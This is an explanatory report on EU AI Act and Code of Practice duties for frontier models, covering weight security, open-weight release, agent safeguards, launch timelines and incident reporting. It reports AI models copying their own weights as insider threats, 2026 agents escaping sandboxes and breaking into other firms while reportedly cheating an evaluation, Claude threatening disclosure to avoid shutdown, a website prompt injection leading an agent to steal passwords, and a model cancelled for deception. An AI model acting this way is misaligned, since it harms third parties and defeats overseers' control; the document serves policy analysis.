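The Code does not expressly name foreign intelligence services. A signatory could try to exclude them by saying that it does not expect a state to attack, but this would be hard to defend for a leading model. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a report that a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage. Although this was misuse rather than theft, it suggests that states already see the value of such models. Protecting a model against a state is much more expensive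 than protecting it against ordinary criminals, so the cost of compliance depends largely on which attackers a signatory plans for.

### Protecting the weights

An appendix to the Code, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists security measures and the objective that each must achieve. For weights that are not public, they include:

| Where the danger arises | What the signatory does |
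|---|---|
| Forgotten copies | Keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights |
| Unauthorised copying | Controls access and triggers an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Storage and transport | Encrypts the weights with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip |
| Temporary storage | Decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, into memory that does not retain them |
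| Use | Where appropriate, runs the model on hardware that shields the weights during computation |
| Data centres | Admits only necessary staff and regularly inspects for unauthorised people or devices |

The signatory must also secure the software that has access to the weights. It approves each program and person individually, requires more than a password, and reviews these permissions at least every six months. One listed method is to limit how fast data can leave, which slows a theft and gives the security team more time to notice it. If each of Model B's 200 billion parameters takes up two bytes, its weights fill 400 gigabytes. A thief could copy them in just over five minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need almost four days at 10 megabits per second.

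A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement in the Model Report. It must also check that its defences work, for example by paying outsiders to report flaws, having testers attack its systems and, where its own expertise is inadequate, commissioning independent reviews.

### Insiders, including the model

Encryption does little to stop an employee who is allowed to decrypt the weights, so the Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. Signatories should also give few people direct access, train staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and periodically test their integrity.

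The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, because it might copy its own weights to another computer or sabotage the training of its successor. The Code lists sandboxes and checks for signs of tampering in the training data as safeguards. A sandbox can fail, as one did in 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that AI companies increasingly use their own agents for internal work, and that an attacker who hijacked one would gain a trusted insider's access without recruiting anyone. A company that vets its employees carefully but gives an agent broad access to its code leaves attackers an easier way to reach that code.

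### When protection starts and ends

Commitment 6 applies to the model's entire lifecycle, so signatories must secure a model before its launch. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, and a late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. OpenAI says it encrypts checkpoints of Astra and similar models and isolates them more strictly. The Code allows a signatory to add protection in stages as a model becomes more capable, so defences can be weaker early in training.

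The commitment ends when the signatory securely deletes the weights or makes them available for public download. Withdrawing a model from sale does not end the commitment. If the developer of Model B replaces the model in 2028 but keeps its weights on an old server, the developer must still protect them.

Commitment 6 exempts only models that are less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible in principle, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But the Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A cautious signatory would not treat a model as inferior if it were worse at most tasks but better at virology. The exemption also does not appear in the Act. The Eduverse text of Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for every systemic-risk model, so an exempt signatory should still be able to explain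 why its protection is adequate.

### Why open-weight models are the hard case

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model on their own computer, study it and change it. They can also leave out the provider's classifiers, bypass its customer checks and fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses requests. Data filtering lasts longer because it keeps knowledge out of the model, but a user with the right material may be able to teach the model what the developer left out.

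Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A provider that finds a serious problem in an online model can suspend it the same day. If the weights are open, the provider can remove its own download page but cannot delete the copies other people have already made, so the "recall" that the Code requires of signatories in some circumstances would accomplish very little.

If the developer of Model B wanted to publish its weights, it could not rely on the test in which all 300 attacks failed, because the safeguards in that test would no longer work once the weights were public. The relevant figure would be the 6% success rate of the version without safeguards, or 18.9% with the safety margin, both above the developer's limit of 2%. The developer would have to remove the dangerous ability, keep the weights private, or justify a different limit. The Code does not ban open-weight release, but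 Measure 4.2 could effectively prevent it for a sufficiently dangerous model.

The Act has no open-source exemption from the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Its open-source exemption from the general documentation and information duties also excludes systemic-risk models. Providers of other models qualify for that exemption only if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model.

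Developers of open models object that this treats openness as a danger and overlooks its benefits. Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model without asking the company's permission. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to another firm, and a small business does not have to worry that its supplier will raise the price or withdraw the product. Open models also keep a few large companies from controlling the technology. These developers also argue that criminals can often get similar help from existing models, and that defenders benefit from the same tools.

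Their critics reply that most of these benefits do not require the most dangerous models to be open. A hospital can keep its records private with a smaller model, and a company can give researchers supervised access to a larger one. They also doubt that defenders always benefit as much as attackers. A software company can repair a flaw within days, but a vaccine for a new pathogen may take months or years. When a criminal uses a downloaded model, no provider can see what he is doing or close his account.

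The disagreement is largely about marginal risk, which may be small if an equally capable model is already available for download. But the first open release of a new capability gives it to everyone at once and weakens the case for restricting later models. It can even free other companies from Commitment 6, since models weaker than the released one are no longer worth stealing. A developer should therefore meet a higher standard of evidence before being the first to release a capability openly.

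The Code suggests that a provider might keep a model's weights private for a time before publishing them, so that it can watch for misuse and others can prepare. This delay works best for cyber risks, because people can repair the software flaws that the model finds. It helps less with biological risks if no defence is being developed. Publishing the weights can make it easier to meet the duty to give independent evaluators access after release, because the Code recognises publication as one way to provide it.

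### Do the safeguards suit AI agents?

In their 2026 article on AI agents, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that many conventional safeguards suit chatbots better than agents. A filter that can detect a request for instructions to make an illegal weapon is less likely to detect an attack that an agent carries out over hundreds of innocent-looking steps. Listing the computers on a network, checking which ones run old software and testing a known flaw are normal work for an administrator, but together they can also be the start of an attack.

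An agent can cause harm even if its user has good intentions. In one case the article describes, instructions that attackers had hidden in a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's passwords and code. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude learned from a fictional company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. Neither case began with a harmful request from the user, so a filter on user requests would have found nothing to block.

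Small failure rates also matter more in long tasks. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 200 steps is about 63%. A safeguard that seems reliable when tested on single replies may therefore be inadequate for a task with hundreds of steps.

The article criticises the Code but finds it comparatively comprehensive and adaptable. The Code's examples include ways to identify agents, rules for communication between them and tools for monitoring incidents. Its wording is broad enough to cover new methods, because signatories must use safeguards appropriate for the model and test it in ways that reflect how customers are expected to use it. A provider that sells an agent and filters only individual requests would struggle to meet that standard. The Code's main weakness is that it does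 not explain what adequate protection for an agent looks like.

The case of Astra suggests that providers can partly adapt their safeguards to agents. OpenAI's monitors check the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop a task partway through. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is also better at avoiding detection. A provider of agents should therefore test its safeguards on complete tasks, including some in which it instructs the model to evade them. It should also limit the agent's permissions so that a missed warning leads to less damage.

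## How do the duties shape the development and release of a model?

Tests and safeguards for a systemic-risk model take months to prepare, so the duties affect a company's plans long before launch. The calendar below follows Model B and assumes its developer has signed the Code. The dates are invented and ignore public holidays. The time limit for the notification comes from Article 52 of the Act, and the others come from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

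| Date | What the developer does | Time limit | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Estimates the training compute | Before the large pre-training run | How large to make the run |
| 15 March | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks after it knows the model will reach the threshold | Whether to contest the classification |
| 12 April | Confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification and at least two weeks before launch | Which results would stop or restrict the model |
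| 19 April | Gives the AI Office the full Framework | Five business days after confirmation | |
| 1 May to 3 June | Pre-trains the model and runs lighter evaluations | At trigger points set in the Framework | Whether to continue, and which safeguards to start building |
| 28 June to 20 August | Carries out the full assessment, with outside testers from 5 to 30 July | Before launch; at least 20 business days suit most evaluations | Launch date and access tiers |
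| 1 September | Launches the model and submits the Model Report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later on certain conditions | |
| From 1 September | Monitors the model | Until it leaves the market | Whether to restrict or withdraw it |
| 15 February 2028 | Releases an upgrade | Assessment and updated report completed first | Whether the upgrade is worth a new assessment |
| 15 August 2028 | Submits the next updated Model Report | Every six months for its most capable models | |
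| 1 September 2028 | Completes its review of the Framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | Whether its rules suit the next model |

### Before training starts

The developer could avoid the notification by making the run smaller. Pre-training on 8 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and about 18 days instead of 33. But compute used for synthetic data and later training also counts, and another 4 × 10^23 operations would bring the total to the threshold. The model would probably be weaker too. Shrinking the run might suit a company already close to the threshold, but it makes little sense for one that wants to compete with the best models.

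The notification starts the four-week period for the Framework, so the developer has to confirm the document by 12 April. Confirming it means getting every approval that the company's own rules require. Model B's training has not begun by then, so the developer must set its risk tiers before it has any results.

The other limit, two weeks before launch, matters when a company learns late that its model is covered. Suppose the developer of Model A notifies the Commission on 1 June and wants to launch on 1 July. The four-week limit would give it until 29 June to confirm its Framework, but the two-week limit moves the deadline to 17 June. A company that already has a Framework can update it instead of writing a new one.

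Besides the risk tiers, the Framework describes who is responsible for what, how the company will update it, and whether outsiders influence release decisions. For example, if a government could ask the developer to hold Model B back, the Framework should describe how that would work. It must also set the trigger points for evaluations during development and explain why the company chose them.

### Trigger points during development

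A trigger point is a moment when the developer has to check what the model can do. The Code suggests defining these moments by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power available to the finished model, or what the model is connected to. The checks are lighter than the full assessment. They can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's detailed standards for model evaluations.

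The developer of Model B sets a trigger at each quarter of its pre-training compute, or about every eight days. At each trigger, it runs an automated set of 200 short hacking tasks overnight. It expected the half-trained model to solve 20% of them, but the model solves 35%. The Code then requires the developer to broaden or deepen its assessment as the results warrant, up to a full assessment. Model B may now need Tier 3 safeguards, such as identity checks, which take longer to build than filters. If the developer learned this only in August, it would have to postpone the launch while it built them.

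Compute-based triggers for evaluation suit pre-training because abilities tend to grow with compute, whereas a fixed date is of little use if the run is delayed. Compute triggers are less useful later, when new tools can make a model more dangerous in a day, so the developer should also set triggers for when the model first uses tools and when staff first use the model. The November 2025 version of METR's model Framework (METR, 2025) includes trigger points for lighter and full evaluations throughout development and deployment.

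In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. The Commission has not confirmed this view, but a company would be taking a risk if it left all its checks until shortly before launch.

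A company chooses its own trigger points, just as it chooses its own risk tiers. It could therefore set only two, both at times when it expects reassuring results. As with the tiers, the AI Office can compare the company's choices with those of other signatories.

### The full assessment and the launch date

Before launch, the developer must complete the full cycle of risk assessment, though it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The results from May are unlikely to be enough for Model B, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in June changed what the model can do.

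The outside testers often determine the earliest possible launch date. If they need 20 business days and start on 5 July, they finish on 30 July, so the developer has to find them while the model is still in training. It publishes a call for evaluators on 3 May and closes it on 28 May, after the 20 business days that the Code suggests. If it had waited until 7 June, the call would have closed on 2 July, three days before testing was due to start, and the developer would still have had to choose the testers, sign contracts and arrange secure access.

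Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said companies receive guidance on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes.

The developer keeps 2 to 20 August free for repairs. One bad result can use up all of that time, because the developer would have to repeat the cycle. It should not promise customers a launch on 1 September before it makes its decision on 20 August.

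### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, The Irish Times, 2026). The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions failures on honesty, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the *New York Times* for the same explanation.

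All three accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI's safety standards, and none attributes it to EU law. The Code would have required the same decision if OpenAI had found the risks unacceptable. But OpenAI has its own reasons to avoid releasing an unreliable model, including protecting its reputation after the earlier break-ins by its agents. The case shows that a late test result can stop a launch, but not that the Act stopped this one.

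### The Model Report and access tiers

The Model Report contains the justification for accepting the risks, the evidence for it and any available reports from outside testers. It also contains the "model specification", which sets out the principles the developer wants the model to follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The report also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts.

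Some of the required information is commercially sensitive, such as a general description of how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. Under the Code, the AI Office will treat this information as confidential in line with the Act and will understand that plans can change. A signatory must submit the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. An American company, for example, might have to withhold some details from the AI Office.

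The developer can submit the full report as late as 22 September, 15 business days after launch, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. It must still submit an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any developments that materially change the risks. This report can omit the full test results and the description of the safeguards, so the AI Office could have the developer's conclusion for three weeks without most of the evidence for it.

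The developer must decide on the access tiers before it finishes the report, because the report describes each version of the model and how their safeguards and risks differ. Model B will have a general version that refuses to write attack code and a less restricted version for vetted security teams. If the developer wanted to add a third version for universities a week before launch, it would first have to assess that version.

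A small early release can also bring the whole schedule forward. Suppose the sales department offers five European banks a free trial of Model B on 1 August. Even a free trial would probably count as placing the model on the market. The full assessment would then have to be finished a month earlier, and the Model Report would be due on 1 August instead of 1 September.

### Who owns, oversees and checks the risk work

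Commitment 8 requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk across all levels of the company. A signatory can choose its own arrangement, but the Code presumes that one like this is adequate, as long as it suits the risks:

| Responsibility | Who has it | At Model B's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | The board's risk committee |
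| Owning the risks and managing them | Executives who run the activities that create them | The heads of research and product |
| Supporting and monitoring the work | An executive who does not run those activities | The chief risk officer |
| Checking that the arrangements are adequate | An audit executive or similar, with internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones | The head of internal audit |

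The head of product is responsible for the risk because she decides what the company builds. If only the safety team were responsible, she could treat a dangerous feature as somebody else's problem. But she is also under pressure to launch on time, so the chief risk officer must have no responsibility for research or products. The auditor checks whether the process works and reports to the board.

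Suppose the head of product wants to keep the 1 September launch date, but the chief risk officer thinks the identity checks need two more weeks of testing. The Code requires the company to assign responsibilities clearly and to describe in the Model Report how it reached its decision, but it does not give the risk officer a veto or specify who settles the dispute. A careful company would decide in advance that such disagreements go to the risk committee, and would record the risk officer's objection even if the committee overruled it.

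The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, if Model B's training uses all 16,000 of the developer's chips, the evaluation team cannot run its checks until the developer frees some. The board must oversee how the company divides these resources.

The Code also calls for a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, employees who say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and protection from retaliation for people who report risks to the authorities. These are harder to check than an organisation chart, but managing risk depends on engineers being willing to report the flaws they notice.

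Smaller companies can use a simpler structure. For example, one member of the supervisory board may take on the oversight that a committee would handle in a larger company. Smaller companies may also include less detail in the Model Report.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring continues until the provider withdraws the model from the market. It is meant to show whether the risks are still acceptable and the Model Report is still accurate. The Code's examples include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of usage records, and searches of public forums and known malware. A provider that builds its own products on the model must also monitor it there.

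On 1 November, an outside researcher finds a reliable way round Model B's safeguards and tells the developer. The developer had listed this in its Model Report as a condition that would invalidate its reasons for going ahead. It repeats its test, and attacks succeed in 9 of 300 runs, or 3%, above its limit of 2%. It therefore has to restrict the model until it has repaired the safeguard and repeated the assessment. It also has to update the Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update.

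The Code encourages this kind of discovery. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for selecting these evaluators, and they may not retaliate against those who follow the rules on matters such as private data. They can delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk or there is another exceptional reason to wait. If the researcher who reported the flaw on 1 November is one of these evaluators, she could normally publish by 13 December, which gives the developer six weeks to repair the safeguard before attackers can read about the flaw.

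### When an upgrade needs a new assessment

A provider has to reassess a model before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the provider's reasons for accepting the risks. Such a change can involve new abilities, access to more tools, more computing power for each task or a new kind of use, whether or not the version number in the product's name changes.

| Planned change to Model B | What it means for the developer |
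|---|---|
| A clearer layout for the chat window | No new assessment if the model's abilities, safeguards and use stay the same |
| A smaller, cheaper version that scores no higher on any relevant test | It may count as "similarly safe or safer", with Model B as the reference |
| Permission to run programs unattended for eight hours | A full assessment and an updated Model Report before release |
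| More training that doubles its success rate in cyber tests | A full assessment and an updated Model Report before release |
| A successor with its own large pre-training run | A new notification if it will reach the compute threshold, and a new assessment |

A provider whose model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" does not need external testing before launch and does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release. It may also be exempt from the six-monthly updates and from publishing a summary of the Model Report. It still has to identify the risks and run lighter benchmarks.

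For external testing, the comparison applies to each risk separately. An upgrade that makes Model B better at hacking but not at biology would need outside testing only for cyber risks. The exemption from six-monthly updates is stricter because it requires the model to be similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

If the developer later discovers that Model B was more dangerous than it thought, the smaller version may lose its status as well. The developer would then have six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped.

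The developer decides that Model B should work unattended for eight hours at a time. To release this upgrade on 15 February 2028, it reserves 3 to 28 January for outside testers and two weeks for fixes. The updated Model Report released with the upgrade also replaces the six-monthly update due on 1 March, so the next update is due on 15 August. A company that releases upgrades often could save effort by combining several improvements into one upgrade with one assessment.

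The Code avoids most needless six-monthly updates. An update is not required if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, or if the provider will release a more capable model within a month.

### The yearly review and the records

By 1 September 2028, a year after launch, the developer has to review its Framework. It checks whether its rules suit the models it has now and those it expects over the next 12 months, and whether it followed them. If it skipped a trigger point in May because the evaluation team was busy, it must record this and, if it could happen again, plan how to prevent that. A serious incident, a near miss or a major change in how the company develops models can require an earlier review.

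The developer must also keep records that the AI Office can ask for. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, along with what the company knows about how others have built the model into their products. The developer must keep these records for at least ten years from launch, which for Model B means until 1 September 2037. It must keep records about serious incidents for at least five years.

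A signatory must also keep track of its main decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods. The Code does not set a separate retention period for this information, but the safest course is to keep it for ten years too. The signatory may store the information in different places and collect it when the AI Office asks. This is risky if, for example, the engineer who chose a safety margin has left and nobody wrote down the reason.

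Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

### Does the Act delay models in Europe?

Technology companies increasingly blame EU rules when products arrive late in Europe. Euronews (2026) reports that they most often cite data protection law, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. An earlier article by CEPA, a think tank, reports that some European policymakers have suspected companies of slowing their releases to make a political point. The companies' explanations are therefore weak evidence on their own that EU rules caused the delays.

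The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 GovAI study of 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It uses public sources to assess the most likely reason for each delay. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU.

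The study counts 68 delays and non-releases across the EU and the UK. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of support for some languages. It finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. The effect on the best models was small. The only delay affecting the model then ranked highest was a 71-day wait for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, and European developers could already use that model through its API.

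Delays also became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the study found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU. However, access to some specialised models was limited to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models, Fable and Mythos. The study suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

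These findings do not settle whether the systemic-risk duties cause delays, because the duties applied for only ten of the 96 months in the study and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) notes in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later. The study has also not been formally peer reviewed.

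The comparison with the United States also misses delays that apply worldwide. If Model B's developer postponed its launch everywhere by two weeks to finish the assessment that EU law requires, the study would record no delay, because Europeans and Americans would get the model on the same day. Such delays are plausible, since a company that has found a serious risk has little reason to release the model elsewhere first. Detecting them would require access to companies' internal schedules.

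In September 2026, after enforcement began, Apple launched a new version of its Siri assistant but initially withheld it from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, as ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports. The exact reasons are not public. An analyst quoted in the article points to a conflict between EU rules and the closed design of Apple's platform. The article mentions the AI Act's transparency rules but gives no evidence that the systemic-risk duties played a part. Apple also withheld the new features from China, where it said it was working through regulatory requirements.

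Defenders of the rules reply that companies are responsible for making a product lawful before offering it in Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Sometimes the law changes a product without keeping it off the market. For example, after Ireland's data protection authority took X to court, the company agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. This case, too, concerned data protection and not the AI Act.

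### What does compliance cost?

Evidence on cost is even thinner than evidence on delay. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, a Korean news article, gives an estimate of about €29,300 a year per system. The article is about high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, so the figure is almost no help in estimating costs for a systemic-risk model, which needs months of specialist testing and strong protection against theft. OpenAI has called the computing cost of monitoring GPT-6 Astra significant, but gave no figure and did not attribute the cost to the Act.

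A useful estimate of compliance costs would separate what the law adds from what a company would do anyway. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety and security measures in the third draft of the Code with what leading companies had already promised or adopted voluntarily. Where the two overlap, the added cost may be mainly paperwork. But public documents do not show how thoroughly a company keeps its promises, and the final Code differs from that draft.

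The same reasoning applies to time. Outside testers have Model B for four weeks, but the developer's own tests run until 23 July anyway, so waiting for the outside testers adds only one week. If the developer had planned no tests of its own, the whole assessment would count as a delay caused by the law. The Act therefore delays careful companies less than careless ones, and a single industry average would hide this difference.

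## What happens when a model causes a serious incident, in testing or after release?

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Commitment 9 of the Code sets fixed deadlines for signatories, the shortest being two days.

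Lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether this duty covers the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The break-ins happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model is on the market.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

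- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. Suppose criminals use Model B to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because her ambulance has to drive to the next city. She never used Model B, but her death can still be a serious incident that the developer has to report.

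In another respect the definition is narrow, because it does not mention cyber-attacks or the theft of a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills this gap by setting a reporting deadline for any "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyber-attacks and the exfiltration of model weights. Exfiltration covers unauthorised access to the weights as well as copying them, even when the model itself does it.

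The Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, so a provider that has not signed the Code could argue that the theft of a model is not a serious incident until someone uses the stolen model to cause one of the listed harms. The Commission could reply that the theft is serious harm to property, even though the owner still has a copy. The argument would be of little use to a signatory because it has undertaken to report the theft anyway.

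The Code calls an event a "near miss" if it could have become a serious incident but did not. Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, but they must update their Model Report if near misses seriously weaken their case that the risks are acceptable. If a serious incident follows, the final report must also include any related pattern of near misses, so a company that records only actual harm will lack some of the evidence it needs.

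### How a provider learns of an incident

Harm from a model often happens far from the company that made it, so signatories must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases in addition to their normal monitoring. They must also help customers and other outsiders report incidents, either to the signatory or to the authorities. In the dental example, the software firm and the dental practice would both need to know whom to contact if the booking assistant started sending patients' records to strangers.

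A company that builds a product on the model may have its own reporting duty, because Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that article does not cover the separate duty of model providers under Article 55(1)(c). For example, if a recruitment tool built on Model B breaks discrimination law once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the tool's provider may have to report this to a national authority, while Model B's developer reports to the AI Office under different rules.

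The Commission expects providers to track relevant information continuously, before any incident occurs, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If Model B's developer deletes its usage logs after 30 days and the police call about an incident after 60, it may be unable to tell whether its model was involved. But the logs can contain personal data, and data protection law limits how long a company may keep it. The developer should therefore decide in advance which records it needs and be able to justify keeping them.

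### The reporting deadlines

The Code sets the deadline for the first report by the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An attack destroys a power company's control system |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | A thief copies Model B's weights |
| A person's death | 10 days | A patient dies after an attack on a hospital |
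| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | An assistant discloses thousands of medical records |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the harm. The signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it cannot wait for proof. The Code sets this period in "days" but uses "business days" elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. It allows for exceptional circumstances but does not define them.

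A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report the theft of a model. One possible reason is that a quick warning about a theft or a cyber-attack can still protect other people, whereas it may take longer to connect a death to a model.

In the first report, the signatory states when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, which model was involved and what chain of events led to the harm. It also describes the evidence of the model's involvement, its own response, any action it recommends to the authorities and any gaps in what it knows. The root cause analysis and any patterns from monitoring can follow later.

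While the incident is unresolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks. It submits a final report with all the required information within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The signatory keeps its records for five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

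The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template follows the Code's list of information but lacks a field that act legal would have expected, showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the rules on data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that the principle has yet to be proven in practice. Article 55(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires the authorities to treat the information as confidential. These protections make reporting easier, but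 a report still gives the regulator a reason to ask questions.

A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline for reporting a serious incident. But if its competitors report thefts within five days, it would struggle to explain how a report after three weeks was "without undue delay".

### An invented theft of model weights

Suppose a thief copies the weights of Model B in March 2028, six months after its launch:

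| Date in 2028 | What happens | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | An alert shows a large transfer of data, which staff assume is a backup | The period may already have started |
| Wednesday 8 March | An engineer finds that the weights went to an unknown server | The five days start, at the latest |
| Friday 10 March | The developer sends its first report | Due by Monday 13 March |
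| 7 April and 5 May | It sends updates | At least every four weeks |
| 26 May | It completes its repairs and a new risk assessment | The incident counts as resolved |
| 25 July | Last day for the final report | 60 days after the resolution |

The developer could argue that it had until 13 March, because it had no reason to suspect a theft before the engineer's discovery. The AI Office might reply that an alert about 400 gigabytes of data leaving the weights server was reason enough, which would make the report due on Saturday 11 March. The developer avoids the dispute by sending the report on Friday, even though it does not yet know who the thief is or how they got in.

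It is harder to decide when the theft is resolved. The developer can change its passwords and block the route the thief used, but it cannot get the copy back. The thief can now run Model B without the classifiers and identity checks that made its release acceptable. This makes the developer's estimate of the cyber risk out of date, so the developer must reassess the risk and update its Model Report. It might also give software companies a list of the flaws that Model B is good at finding, so they can fix them. If the developer only changed its passwords and declared the theft resolved, it could stop sending the four-weekly updates without having reduced the danger to anyone else.

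On Tuesday 18 April, the police tell the developer that criminals have used the stolen model to attack a hospital. The Code defines "use" as use by the signatory or by other actors, so the attack counts even though thieves carried it out. The developer must report a cyber-attack within five days, by 23 April. If a patient died, it must report the death by 28 April. If the attack irreversibly disrupted the hospital's work, the first report is due by 20 April.

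On the first day, the developer may not know whether the hospital can restore its systems, so the safest course is to meet the two-day deadline and correct the details later. The developer should also treat the attack as a new incident. The Code lets a signatory combine similar incidents that happen within the same reporting period, but a theft in March and a hospital attack in April are neither very similar nor close together in time.

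### The testing incidents of 2026

The first real test of these rules began on 9 July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models were involved, including the company's flagship, Sol, and that they were trying to cheat on the evaluation.

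OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Although OpenAI was running the test, it did not find out until four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the tests dated back to April. The problem may be more widespread. In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

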